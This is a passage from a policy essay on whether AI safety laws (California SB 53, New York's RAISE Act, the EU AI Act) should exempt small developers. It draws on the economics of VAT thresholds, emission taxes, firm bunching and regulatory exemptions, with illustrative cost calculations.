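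The report expressed caution about general measures of a developer's size. It described compute as the most attractive measure of cost but said it was better to combine it with other measures for most purposes. SB 53 combines compute with revenue, which is a measure of the developer's size. It contains no threshold based on tests or use.

A university lab with a dangerous open protein model would fall below most developer-level and cost-level thresholds. It might well fall below an impact-level threshold too, because few people need such a specialised tool and nobody can reliably count the users once the weights are public. Only a model-level threshold would be likely to cover it. Newsom had warned about smaller models, but he signed SB 53, which exempts them. His defenders could reply that SB 53 mainly requires transparency, so exempting these models matters less than it would in a law meant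 to prevent disasters.

### Does ESM3 fall under the EU's AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act has two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models. Providers of ordinary models must keep documentation and share information about them. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate those models and reduce their risks. Both tiers cover only general-purpose models, so the provider of a biological model that doesn't meet that definition has no duties under this part of the Act, however dangerous the model is.

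The Commission has published guidelines on the definition of a general-purpose model. Their main criterion is that a model took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train and can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video (Hopkins, 2025, *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*). A model that misses this criterion can still be general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

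Hopkins, who works on health security policy at Johns Hopkins University, uses the largest version of the protein model ESM3 as her test case. Training it took 10<sup>24</sup> operations, ten times the guideline figure, and it is available in the EU. A literal reader could still exclude it because it generates protein sequences. She thinks the Commission should clarify that such models are covered, and suggests two ways to do so.

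One approach is to count protein sequences as language. ESM3 processes and generates strings of amino acids whose order carries meaning, much as word order does, and the guidelines don't require the language to be human. Their examples use the phrase "natural language", but Hopkins points out that the list isn't exhaustive.

This argument seems weak. By the same reasoning, a program that writes out chess moves generates language, since the order of the moves also carries meaning, but it can only play chess. The Commission presumably chose language as a sign of generality because people can use it to discuss almost anything, which they can't do with protein sequences.

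Her other argument, based on the exception, is better. The Commission associates generality with communicating, storing knowledge and reasoning, and Hopkins argues that ESM3 does all three when it works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. Whether these count as a wide range of distinct tasks depends on how one divides them. A biologist might see prediction and design as different tasks, while a lawyer might group both under modelling proteins. She adds that developers can link narrow biological tools, so that one designs a virus and another predicts its effects. That is a good reason to worry about these tools, but the Act classifies models one at a time, so what they can do in combination doesn't make each one general.

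Whether ESM3 is general-purpose matters mainly because the Commission can designate particular general-purpose models, but no others, as posing systemic risk. If ESM3 is general-purpose but not designated, its provider only has to document it, because it used a tenth of the 10<sup>25</sup> operations above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Act's criteria for designation mention biological sequences, so the drafters evidently thought that a biological model might qualify.

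Hopkins would rather have a general clarification than leave officials to judge models individually, because a model that nobody brings to the Commission's attention would remain unregulated. But judging models individually would let the Commission pick out a few worrying ones without giving paperwork to every harmless model above 10<sup>23</sup>, an advantage she doesn't discuss.

Two exemptions would protect many small developers even if Hopkins won the argument. The Act doesn't apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which would cover much university work. Hopkins argues that ESM3 falls outside this exemption because it has commercial uses. The Act also exempts providers of free and open-source models from most of the documentation duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They must still have a copyright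 policy and summarise their training data. The open-source exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, so a model designated as such would lose it.

### Three invented developers

Three invented developers show how the rules work. The first, a New York university lab, trains a protein model with 10<sup>22</sup> operations, purely for research, and posts the weights online. The second, a start-up with 15 staff and $2 million in revenue, takes an open language model that another company trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and cheaply fine-tunes it to find software weaknesses. The third, a biology company with $40 million in revenue, trains a protein model with 10<sup>24</sup> operations and sells access to it. The table assumes that each developer operates wherever the rule applies.

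| Rule | University lab | Cyber start-up | Biology company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Outside: too little compute | Outside: too little compute | Outside: too little compute |
| New York, original RAISE bill | Outside: too little compute; academic research also exempt | Outside: too little compute and spending | Outside: too little compute and spending |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | Outside: too little compute; academic research also exempt | Outside: too little compute | Outside: too little compute |
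| Illinois, SB 315 | Outside: too little compute | Outside: too little compute | Outside: too little compute |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Outside: too little compute | Outside: too little compute | Outside: too little compute |
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | Outside: below 10<sup>23</sup> | Outside: not biological, and below 10<sup>26</sup> | Covered: above 10<sup>23</sup> |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Outside: below 10<sup>23</sup>; research exemption probably applies | Probably outside: the fine-tuning is too small | Disputed: above 10<sup>23</sup>, but may not be general-purpose |

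The biology company would need a hundred times as much compute to reach the American threshold, and the university lab ten thousand times as much. Lowering the compute threshold alone would achieve little. If California reduced it to 10<sup>23</sup> and counted protein models as foundation models, the biology company would become a frontier developer. It would have to publish its model's release date and intended uses, but because its revenue is far below $500 million, it would not have to publish a risk assessment, which most biological models lack. To require risk assessments from such companies, a state would have to change the revenue threshold too.

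Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the start-up, that would be about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, far more than cheap fine-tuning takes. The original developer would still have duties, but it may know nothing about the cyber version.

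In America the start-up might count as a frontier developer if it began with an open model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so the original company's training shouldn't count against the start-up. But Illinois's engrossed text and the FRONTIER Act lack those words, and both include the original training run when they measure a model's compute. A regulator could argue that anyone who fine-tunes a big enough open model is a frontier developer. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since it would place duties on small companies that had spent almost nothing.

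Even then, the state laws would fit the start-up's model badly. They treat a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. That part of the definition wouldn't cover an attack by a criminal who used the model to find a weakness and then broke in himself. The FRONTIER Act also includes help with developing a "cyber weapon", if the help isn't publicly available.

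## When does economic theory favour exempting small producers of harm?

The invented university lab trained its model with 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so no rule in the table covered it. Suppose a government replaced thresholds with a 10% tax on the cost of training compute, starting from the first operation. If 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost $100 million and the cost is proportional to the number of operations, a company that trains a model of that size would owe $10 million. The lab would spend $10,000 on compute and owe $1,000.

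Filing might well cost the lab more than the $1,000 it would owe in tax. Someone would have to work out how many operations the project used on shared chips, keep the records and complete the return. If this takes $2,000 of staff time, and the tax authority spends another $500 on each return, 1,000 such labs would pay $1 million in tax, but their returns would cost $2.5 million to prepare and process. It would take 10,000 such labs to pay as much tax as the one large company.

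Computing may cost more than this. Epoch AI's estimate for a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations implies that the lab would spend tens of thousands of dollars and owe several thousand. The tax might then bring in more than it cost to collect, but it wouldn't make anyone much safer, because the lab could reduce its bill only by using less computation. It would owe the same amount whether it posted the weights online or checked the identity of every user, and whether its model designed industrial enzymes or parts of viruses. Exempting small developers from such a tax would therefore make little difference to safety. The charge would have to depend on the hazard to change what the lab does.

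### Weighing harm against paperwork

The basic economic test is to exempt a developer if the expected harm that regulating it would prevent is less than the cost of compliance and administration. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Bradford's argument for small business exemptions is a version of this test in which the harm prevented grows with a firm's output but much of the cost is fixed.

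The test depends on how much harm the rule would prevent, which can be far less than the harm the developer might enable. Suppose a model has an expected harm of $1 million a year. Because its weights have been public for two years, a new duty on its developer would reduce that harm by only 1%, or $10,000 a year. If the duty cost $50,000 a year, the developer should be exempt despite the danger.

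Economists have studied the same trade-off for value-added tax, which firms pay on the difference between what they sell and what they buy. Firms usually have to register once their annual turnover passes a threshold. *The optimal threshold for a value-added tax* (Keen and Mintz, 2004) derives a simple rule for the best threshold when firms' sizes are fixed.

Call a firm's turnover *z*, the share of turnover that is value added *v*, and the tax rate *t*. The firm pays *tvz* in tax. This payment isn't a gain to society in itself, because the firm loses what the government receives. The gain comes from the assumption that an extra pound of public money is worth more than a pound in private hands, perhaps because it lets the government cut a more damaging tax. If a pound of public money is worth *g* pounds, registering the firm brings a gain of (*g* − 1)*tvz*. On the other side are the government's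 administrative cost, *A*, and the firm's compliance cost, *C*. The government pays *A* out of public money, so it counts *g* times. The two sides balance at a turnover of

*z*\* = (*gA* + *C*) / ((*g* − 1)*tv*)

Suppose, for illustration, that administration costs £100 per firm, compliance costs £500, the tax rate is 20%, value added is 40% of turnover, and a pound of public money is worth £1.20. The best threshold is £620 divided by 0.016, or £38,750. If compliance cost £1,000 instead, the threshold would rise to £70,000. The value of public money, *g*, is partly a political choice. Creedy (2016), in *The Optimal Threshold for GST on Imported Goods*, makes this explicit for a tax on goods ordered online from abroad, where the best threshold reflects the decision maker's value judgements.

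This formula leaves out harm because a value-added tax exists to raise money. If public money were worth no more than private money, the bottom of the fraction would be zero and no firm would be worth registering. For a corrective tax or a safety rule, the gain on the bottom of the fraction must instead be the harm avoided. If covering a firm avoids *h* pounds of harm for every pound of its turnover, the best threshold becomes (*gA* + *C*) / *h*. But if the harm is unrelated to turnover, turnover drops out of the equation and there is no best threshold.

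### Why exempting most farms can make sense

*Optimal coverage of an emission tax in the presence of monitoring, reporting* (De Cara, Henry and Jayet, 2018) applies the test to a case where larger producers do tend to cause more harm. It simulates a tax on greenhouse gases from 3.7 million European farms. In the model, farmers cut emissions by changing their crops, their animals' feed or the size of their herds, until cutting another tonne would cost more than paying the tax. The government has to measure each taxed farm's emissions, which costs an average of €275 per farm in the main scenario.

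The researchers assume that each tonne of emissions does €30 of damage. Taxing every farm at that rate would bring benefits of about €544 million after subtracting what farmers spend on reducing emissions, but monitoring would cost €1,017 million, so society would lose about €474 million. However, a quarter of the farms produce about 80% of the emissions. Taxing only farms that emit more than about 370 tonnes a year would exempt 91.5% of farms but only about half of the emissions, and society would gain €124 million. If the exemption covered fewer than about 73% of farms, society would be better off with no tax.

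The best threshold depends heavily on the assumed damage per tonne. At €100, the government should exempt only about 41% of farms, and at €5 it should exempt them all. Cheaper monitoring also lowers the threshold. If monitoring cost €127 per farm, the best threshold would exempt 78.5% of farms, compared with 99.99% at €1,522.

De Cara and colleagues also tested thresholds based on stand-ins for emissions. Farmers already report their land and livestock, so a threshold based on either would be easier to run. A livestock threshold reduced the gain by €37 million, and a land threshold reduced it by €58 million, nearly half of the total, even though the farms with little land are mostly the ones with low emissions. Revenue is surely a worse guide to the danger of an AI model than land is to a farm's emissions, so a revenue threshold could lose much more of the possible gain.

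De Cara and colleagues' result also depends on the benefit of covering a farm growing faster with its size than the cost of monitoring it. They note that if the two grow at the same rate, the government should tax either every farm or none. If the cost grows faster, the government should tax only small farms, which is the opposite of what most laws do.

Small AI developers may be close to the same-rate case. If, within a group of them, dangerous models are as common among the smallest as among the largest, and compliance costs each developer the same, exempting the smaller half would halve both the cost of the rule and the harm it avoids. If covering all of them costs three times what it saves, covering half of them does too. Moving the threshold can change the size of the loss, but it can't turn the loss into a gain as it did for the farms.

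### Firms that shrink to become exempt

De Cara and colleagues assume that farmers can't change the figure that decides whether they are exempt, for example because the government uses past emissions. But most thresholds give firms a reason to stay small. A notch is a threshold at which a firm's total cost jumps, and bunching is the excess of firms just below it.

Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson (2011), in *Tax policy and the missing middle*, show that exempting small firms from a tax can be worthwhile even if it causes bunching. In their model, the government spends a fixed amount on collecting tax from each firm, whatever its size. Exempting small firms saves this money, but some medium-sized firms then cut their output to qualify, which leaves a gap in the middle of the size range. The government may still do best to grant the exemption because of the savings. The tax in their model exists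 to raise revenue, so a firm's reduced output counts only as a loss.

If what the firm produces is harmful, shrinking can be a benefit. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) models this case. In the model, firms sell the same product at the same price, but more efficient firms make more of it. Each unit harms outsiders. Regulation reduces the harm per unit, though not to zero, and costs each regulated firm a fixed sum plus an amount for every unit it makes. A firm is exempt if its output is at or below a threshold. The regulator can see how much a firm produces but not how efficient it is.

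Firms in this model fall into three groups. The most efficient firms produce well above the threshold and comply. Moderately efficient firms produce exactly at the threshold. Some of these would have produced more under a regulation without exemptions, while others would have produced less or closed. The least efficient firms produce less than the threshold and operate as if there were no regulation. No firm produces just above the threshold, because the profit from a few extra units wouldn't cover the cost of complying.

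Now suppose the regulator raises the threshold slightly. Some firms that used to comply will find it profitable to drop down to the new threshold, and the firms already sitting at the threshold will each produce a little more. Kaplow shows that only these two responses affect whether the change is worthwhile:

Net gain = (number of firms that drop) × (each one's harm before − its harm after) + (extra profit − extra harm, added up over the firms at the threshold)

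Suppose, for illustration, that a firm complying with the rules makes 1,000 units that each do £2 of harm, or £2,000 in total. It then cuts its output to the exemption threshold of 300 units, and each unit now does £5 of harm, or £1,500 in total. Total harm falls by £500 because the cut in output outweighs the extra harm per unit. If the threshold were 500 units, the firm would do £2,500 of harm after the cut, and total harm would rise by £500. The break-even threshold is 400 units.

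The second part of the formula can also be positive or negative. When a firm at the threshold makes one more unit, it earns the price minus the cost of production, and outsiders suffer £5 of harm. The most efficient firms at the threshold might earn more than £5 on that unit. The least efficient earn almost nothing on it, because they were already making about as much as they wanted, so their extra unit is a net loss to society. The regulator has to add up the gains and losses across all the firms at the threshold. If the best threshold lies between the two ends of the range, the two parts of the formula sum to zero there.

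Compliance costs don't appear in the formula, even though saving them is the usual reason for an exemption. A firm that is only just willing to shrink to the threshold loses as much profit on forgone sales as it saves in compliance costs. These amounts cancel in the calculation of social welfare, leaving only the change in harm. In the farm study, by contrast, a newly exempt farm saves the monitoring cost without shrinking, so higher monitoring costs support a higher threshold.

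Compliance costs still have indirect effects in Kaplow's model. When they rise, the firm that is undecided between complying and shrinking to the threshold is larger and more efficient. It would give up more harmful output by shrinking, which is a reason for a higher threshold. But higher costs also change how many firms are undecided, how readily they shrink and which firms end up at the threshold. Each of these changes could favour a higher or a lower threshold, so Kaplow concludes that higher compliance costs need not justify a higher one.

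The best exemption threshold can be zero, however expensive compliance is. An exemption keeps some firms in business that would otherwise close, and society may be better off if they close. Suppose each unit a firm produces costs £8 to make, sells for £10 and does £5 of harm. The firm earns £2 per unit, but society as a whole loses £3. Compliance costs that close this firm do some good, even if the regulation doesn't make the product safer.

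Kaplow also shows that a tax on output would do better than pointless paperwork, or any other regulation that only works by making production expensive, because a tax discourages harmful output without wasting resources on compliance.

He then considers a government that can use both regulation and taxes. It could tax each unit at a rate equal to the harm the unit does, with a lower rate for regulated firms, and let every firm choose whether to be regulated. A large firm would usually accept the cost of complying to get the lower rate, and a small one would usually pay the higher rate. Each firm would make the choice that was best for society, so none would need an exemption.

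The AI version might set a low charge for managed access, which limits the model to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked, and a higher charge for open weights. Unlike the compute tax, this would give the developer a reason to choose the safer kind of release. But the government would have to know roughly how much harm each choice was likely to cause. In *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions and Corrective Taxes*, an earlier version of the paper, Kaplow (2013) notes that a government that can't observe harm may still be able to observe output or employment, and that taxing such quantities can usefully supplement regulation. For AI models, the obvious quantities to tax are revenue and compute, but these may be poor proxies for harm.

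### When harm does not follow output

In Kaplow's model, shrinking to become exempt can be useful because harm is proportional to the number of units a firm produces. Suppose a law exempts AI developers with less than $50 million in revenue, and a company with $60 million turns customers away until it qualifies. If the company has also posted its model's weights online, people who have downloaded them can still use them as before. The company no longer has to assess or reduce the danger, and losing customers does not reduce the harm to make up for that. Shrinking would then always increase harm, as long as the regulation had been doing any good.

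A threshold based on compute could work differently, because a developer that trains a smaller model to avoid the duties may end up with a less capable and therefore less dangerous one. This effect is more plausible for chatbots than for biological tools, whose dangerous abilities may depend less on compute.

Kaplow also assumes that every unregulated unit does the same harm, whoever makes it. But most small AI developers make harmless models, and a few may make very dangerous ones. A tax set at the average harm would charge most developers for harm they don't cause, while those with dangerous models would pay a small fraction of what they should. No developer could lower its tax by making its model safer.

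Two other assumptions fail in ways that favour an exemption. In the economic model, a product's price measures its worth, so society can spare a firm that can't cover its costs. A lab that gives away a protein model earns nothing from it, though other researchers may use it to develop a drug. If compliance costs made the lab abandon the project, society could lose far more than the lab's income.

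The other assumption is that firms maximise profit. Compliance costs cancel out only because the undecided firm weighs them against lost profit, and a professor with a fixed grant doesn't make that comparison. If she has to spend $50,000 of the grant on compliance, she has $50,000 less for research. An exemption would save that money without her giving up any sales. Compliance costs therefore count in full for university labs, as they do in the basic test.

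### Developers that cannot pay for the harm

A government could exempt small developers from regulation and rely on the courts to make them pay for any harm afterwards. But the threat of being sued does little to deter a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof.

Kaplow points out that small firms are more likely to be unable to pay for the harm they cause, and that they have less of a reputation to protect. The economist Steven Shavell and others treat inability to pay as a standard reason to regulate in advance instead of waiting for lawsuits. Kaplow finds it ironic that lawmakers so often exempt the firms to which this reasoning applies most strongly.

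In an illustrative case, a lab has $2 million in assets and a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the lab can't lose more than its $2 million, so its expected loss from lawsuits is at most $200 a year. If it could halve the danger by spending $300,000, society would avoid $5 million of expected harm a year, but the lab would reduce its own expected loss by only $100 a year. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives the lab almost no reason to take the precaution, though its researchers might take it anyway because they care about the consequences.

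Limited assets can also affect who does dangerous work. Kaplow cites a 1990 study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins that found a large increase in the number of small companies in hazardous industries exposed to liability. A large AI company could likewise contract risky work out to a small company. California's aggregation rule counts the revenue of affiliates, but an independent contractor may not qualify as an affiliate.

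A tax based on hazard could be collected before any disaster, but it would also be limited by what the lab can pay. A charge equal to the lab's full expected harm would be $10 million a year, five times everything the lab owns, so the lab would have to give up the model or find a safer way to release it. If managed access reduced the charge to a few thousand dollars, the tax could work well without raising much money. If even the safest release carried a charge of $1 million, the tax would in practice ban the model for university labs and permit it for rich companies, although it would be equally dangerous in the hands of either.

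Small firms are also expensive to police. Basu and Dixit (2017), in *Too Small to Regulate*, compare 100 independent burger shops with a single company that owns 100 outlets. Breaking a food safety rule doubles a shop's profit, and the heaviest possible penalty is to take the shop's entire profit. An independent shop will break the rule unless its chance of being inspected is at least 50%, so the government needs at least 50 inspectors, each visiting one shop.

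One inspector is enough to deter the large company. If it breaks the rule at one outlet, its profit rises from 100 units to 101, but there is a 1% chance that the inspector visits that outlet and the company loses everything. Its expected profit is 99% of 101, or 99.99, slightly less than the 100 it would earn by complying. Breaking the rule at more outlets lowers its expected profit further. The company therefore has a reason to monitor its own outlets, which saves the government much of the work.

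Basu and Dixit admit that a court would be unlikely to take a large company's entire profit because of one bad outlet, so the true difference is probably smaller. They also weigh the savings against the higher prices that come with less competition. With six inspectors, the government in their example could police five companies with 20 outlets each, which would preserve some competition.

Their argument implies that covering small developers has a higher administrative cost, which is a reason to exempt them. But the limit on penalties that makes small developers hard to police also gives them less reason to be careful if nobody polices them. A government could partly solve this by making universities responsible for their labs. A university with 100 labs resembles the company with 100 outlets, since it has far more to lose than any one lab does and can check on its labs itself. It would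 have to check them before they published a model's weights, because a later penalty wouldn't get the weights back.

### A thousand small developers

The first calculation assumed that a rule would cost each of 1,000 small developers $20,000. Suppose instead that full compliance costs $300,000 a year per developer, including the regulator's costs, but halves the danger of any hazardous model. As before, 20 of the developers have such a model. Each of the 20 has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of enabling $100 billion of harm, so one such disaster would occur about every 500 years. All these numbers are illustrative.

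Each of the 20 hazardous developers causes an expected $10 million of harm a year, or $200 million in total. Covering all 1,000 developers would cost $300 million and avoid $100 million of harm, so it fails the basic test. Covering only the 20 would pass, because it avoids $5 million of harm per developer at a cost of $300,000 each. Covering any of the other 980 costs the same amount and avoids no harm.

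Suppose the regulator has a screening test, perhaps a short assessment of what each model can do, that costs $2,000 per developer. It flags 80% of hazardous developers and 5% of the others. Only flagged developers have to comply in full.

| Step | Number of developers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Screen everyone | 1,000 | $2 million |
| Full compliance for hazardous developers the screen finds | 16 | $4.8 million |
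| Full compliance for harmless developers flagged by mistake | 49 | $14.7 million |
| Total | | $21.5 million |

The screen misses four hazardous developers, but covering the other 16 avoids $80 million of expected harm. Although most of the money is still spent on harmless developers, the policy has a net gain of $58.5 million a year, compared with a loss of $200 million from covering everyone.

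The right policy depends on the probability of disaster, which nobody knows. The next table varies that probability, keeps everything else the same, and shows the net gain or loss compared with exempting all 1,000 developers.

| Yearly chance for each hazardous developer | Cover everyone | Screen first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | +$1,700 million | +$1,578.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | +$700 million | +$778.5 million |
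| 1 in 10,000 | −$200 million | +$58.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | −$290 million | −$13.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −$299 million | −$20.7 million |

If the chance is below about 1 in 37,000, even the screen costs more than it saves, and the government should exempt every developer. Above about 1 in 700, it should cover everyone, because the harm from the four developers that the screen misses outweighs the cost of covering the harmless ones. Between those values it should screen, and the range is wide enough that a regulator could be wrong about the chance by a factor of ten and still be right to screen. Without a screen, the regulator would have to decide whether the chance was above or below about 1 in 3,300.

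Waiting for evidence wouldn't help much. Even if each of the 20 developers had a 1 in 500 chance of causing a disaster each year, there would still be about a two in three chance of ten years without one.

The screen's accuracy also matters, especially for harmless developers, because there are so many of them. At the original probability of 1 in 10,000, the policy would produce a net loss if the screen wrongly flagged more than about a quarter of them. Missing more of the hazardous developers would matter less. If the screen found only eight of the 20, the policy would still produce a net gain of about $21 million.

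If the screen relies on developers' own answers, a developer with a hazardous model can save $300,000 by making the model sound harmless, and a $2,000 assessment leaves little money for checking those answers. But the regulator could afford to spend $20,000 per developer. The whole policy would then cost $39.5 million, and it would still avoid $80 million of harm if the better checks kept the screen as accurate as assumed.

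## Do firms stay small to remain exempt, and would AI developers?

In 2019/20, 4,445 British construction firms had a turnover between £84,000 and £85,000, but only 1,425 had one between £85,000 and £86,000, according to figures from the British tax authority, HMRC, cited in *The VAT cliff edge*. Firms had to register for value-added tax (VAT) once their turnover passed £85,000. Many of those just below the threshold had probably held down their turnover, or at least the turnover they reported, since it is hard to think of another reason for such a large drop.

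If AI developers stayed small to remain exempt, an exemption would cover more of them than its drafters intended. Evidence from other industries suggests they might, though the incentive depends on how much a developer would save and how easily it could get below the threshold.

### How economists measure bunching

Measuring bunching requires estimating how many firms of each size there would be without the threshold. Liu, Lockwood and colleagues did this in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, using about 3.4 million annual records from almost a million British companies between 2004 and 2015. They sorted the companies into £1,000 bands by how far each one's turnover was from that year's VAT threshold, then fitted a smooth curve to the number of companies in each band. They left out the bands from £14,000 below the threshold to £24,000 above it, where bunching would distort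 the numbers.

The curve gives the expected number of companies in the ignored range. There were more companies than expected just below the threshold and fewer above it. The researchers chose the range so that the excess and the shortfall were almost equal, as they should be if the missing companies had moved below the threshold.

The excess was 1.36 times the number of companies expected in one band, with a standard error of 0.2. This means there were about as many extra companies below the threshold as would normally have turnovers within a £1,400 range. Liu and colleagues treat this as a lower bound because they had to use turnover from corporation tax returns, which define it slightly differently from the VAT rules.

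Bunching also varied a lot around the average, and companies with more to lose from registering for VAT bunched more. On average, 43% of the companies below the threshold had registered anyway. A registered company must charge VAT on its sales, but it can reclaim the VAT on its purchases, and its registered customers can reclaim the VAT it charges them. Among companies that seemed unlikely to register voluntarily, the excess was about 0.5 in the industries that sell least to the public and about 1.4 in those that sell most to it.

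This suggests that AI developers might be less likely to bunch just below the threshold if complying brought some benefit, such as easier access to customers or research data. Some exempt developers might then volunteer to comply.

Counting firms on each side of a threshold is less informative than comparing the counts with a fitted curve. SME Web's *Thousands of businesses deliberately restricting growth to avoid VAT threshold* reports that the number of firms below the current £90,000 threshold rose from 671,100 to 683,700 in 2025, while the number between £90,000 and £150,000 fell from 306,300 to 280,400. An accountancy firm told SME Web that thousands of businesses were choosing not to grow. That may well be true, but a weak year for trade could produce the same figures.

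### Doing less work or reporting less

A firm can get below a threshold by doing less business, by splitting itself into several firms or by reporting less business than it does. All three make firms bunch just below the threshold in the data, but only the first reduces the activity that the government wants to tax or regulate. Liu and colleagues found some signs that companies under-reported their turnover, but couldn't say how much of the bunching this explained.

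*Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold* (Liu, Lockwood and Tam, 2024) examines growth instead. The VAT threshold rose most years, so the paper compares firms with the same turnover when the threshold was close and when it was further away. Annual growth slowed by up to 2 percentage points near the threshold, from an average of 7%. Growth in firms' costs slowed similarly. A firm that was only hiding sales would still have to buy materials and pay staff, so the researchers think most of the slowdown was real.

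Firms that hold their turnover down may not always be doing less work. Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *Is the VAT threshold in the UK too high?* lists ways they do it, including turning down work, stopping advertising and asking customers to buy the materials themselves. A builder who does the last of these reports lower turnover and costs but builds the same wall. This is legal, and in the data it would look as if the firm had really shrunk.

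Pakistan provides a test in the other direction, because it doubled its VAT threshold from 5 million to 10 million rupees. *Size-Based Policies and Firm Growth* (Bashir, Farooq and colleagues, 2024) compares firms that the old threshold had held back with firms that it hadn't. Revenue at the held-back firms rose by about 38% relative to the others, and costs rose by about 21%. The rise in costs suggests that these firms did expand, though the larger rise in revenue may mean that some also stopped hiding sales.

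### France's missing firms

The best-known study of bunching concerns French employment law. Firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and send the government a detailed monthly report on their employment contracts, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records to estimate the cost of these duties, with manufacturers in 2000 as its main sample.

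Firm sizes usually follow a power law, meaning the number of firms falls by the same proportion each time size doubles. Researchers estimate that France should have about 29% as many firms with 100 employees as with 50. The French data follow this pattern up to about 45 employees. More firms than expected have 46 to 49 employees, and fewer have 50 to 58. From about 59, the pattern resumes at a lower level.

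The reduced number of large firms implies that the rules make each worker about 2.3% more expensive. A one-off cost would have created a gap just above 50 workers, but wouldn't have reduced the number of much larger firms. The bulge below 50 is smaller than a 2.3% cost alone would produce, so the researchers infer that something offsets most of the cost when a firm first reaches 50 workers. They suggest that firms may learn something useful from the reports they must write. By these estimates, hiring the fiftieth worker costs a firm an extra fifth of one worker's annual wage.

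Garicano and colleagues put the total loss from the works council rules at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The higher figure includes unemployment that arises because French wages can't fall far enough to compensate employers. Within the 1.3%, the output lost because firms stay small is only 0.02% of GDP. Nearly all the rest is the cost of the duties, which the researchers count as pure waste.

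The firms that reported 49 employees may have had more. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) report in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* that the peak at 49 appears in the numbers employers declare on tax forms, but not in numbers reconstructed from individual workers' social security records. They conclude that a large proportion of employers manipulate the figure they declare.

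Garicano and colleagues thought under-reporting was unlikely to matter much. Employers who lie risk heavy fines and prison, and in 2009 France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Firms just below the threshold also invested more per worker, as one would expect if they were buying machines instead of hiring. But a firm that employs 52 people and declares 49 will also appear to invest more per worker, because the researcher divides its investment by too few people. In the social security data they used as a check, the drop at 50 was still there but less clear. Under-reporting would easily explain that difference, so it probably accounts for a good part of the peak.

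There is less evidence that firms split up to stay under the threshold. The drop at 50 also appears among independent firms, which have no subsidiaries to spread workers across. Counting each business group's subsidiaries together makes the drop less pronounced, so some groups may have split for this reason.

### Carbon thresholds and new plants

Many carbon-pricing schemes exempt small emitters. California, Quebec, Chile, Saskatchewan and Singapore all set the threshold at 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, according to Oumarou's list in *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* (2024). Alberta set it at 100,000 tonnes and Britain at 2,500.

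Oumarou studied California, where large emitters have had to buy permits since 2013, using emissions that firms reported from 2008 to 2021. On average, about 40% of firms were below the 25,000-tonne threshold, but they produced only 1.12% of emissions. Many more firms were just below the threshold in 2013 than in 2011, before the scheme began, and in 2013 the number of firms dropped sharply at the threshold.

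When he left out firms that weren't in the 2011 data, the clustering disappeared. He argues that an existing plant can't cheaply change how much it emits, while the owner of a new plant can design it to stay below the threshold. This is plausible, but some of the apparent newcomers could be old plants that had only just started to report. The share of firms below the threshold rose by more than 10 percentage points in 2012, which seems fast if new factories were the cause. The break at the threshold was also statistically significant in only some of the later years, including 2015 and 2017.

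If Oumarou is right, AI developers should find it easier than most firms to respond to a compute threshold. A developer chooses how much computation to use each time it trains a model from scratch, much as an owner chooses the size of a new plant. A developer can't adjust its revenue or staff as freely.

### Why a low threshold is more tempting

The incentive to bunch at a notch depends on how the compliance cost compares with the profit from growing. Suppose a developer keeps a fixed share *m* of its revenue as profit, and must pay a compliance cost *C* each year once its revenue passes a threshold *T*. At the threshold it earns *mT*. If it grows to revenue *R*, it earns *mR* − *C*. Growth therefore leaves it worse off until its revenue reaches

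*R* = *T* + *C*/*m*

The table applies this to illustrative cases with a profit margin of 20%.

| Revenue threshold | Yearly compliance cost | Growth is unprofitable up to | Growth needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $5 million | $525 million | 5% |
| $1 million | $300,000 | $2.5 million | 150% |
| $1 million | $20,000 | $1.1 million | 10% |
| $1 million | $2,000 | $1.01 million | 1% |

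A company with $500 million in revenue can pass the threshold with one good quarter, even though its compliance cost is much larger in dollars. A company at $1 million would have to grow to two and a half times its size to justify a $300,000 cost. So a legislature that lowers a revenue threshold to reach small developers, without changing the duties, gives developers near the new threshold a much stronger reason to stay small.

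The last two rows show a way to prevent this. If small developers only have to complete a cheap assessment, like the screening test in the earlier example, few will give up sales to avoid it. Developers that the assessment flags would still face the full cost, but if the assessment applied to everyone, they couldn't escape that cost by staying small.

The calculation overstates the incentive for some start-ups to stay small. Investors often accept losses for years, and a company that expects to earn $50 million won't stop at $1 million to save $300,000. The notch matters more to firms with modest prospects or thin margins, such as a small consultancy that sells a narrow cyber model to a few dozen clients. If the consultancy kept only 10% of its revenue as profit, it would need $4 million in revenue to cover the $300,000 cost and still earn as much as it did at $1 million. Kaplow's finding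 that bunching can reduce harm wouldn't apply if the consultancy had already published its model's weights.

### How an AI developer could stay below the line

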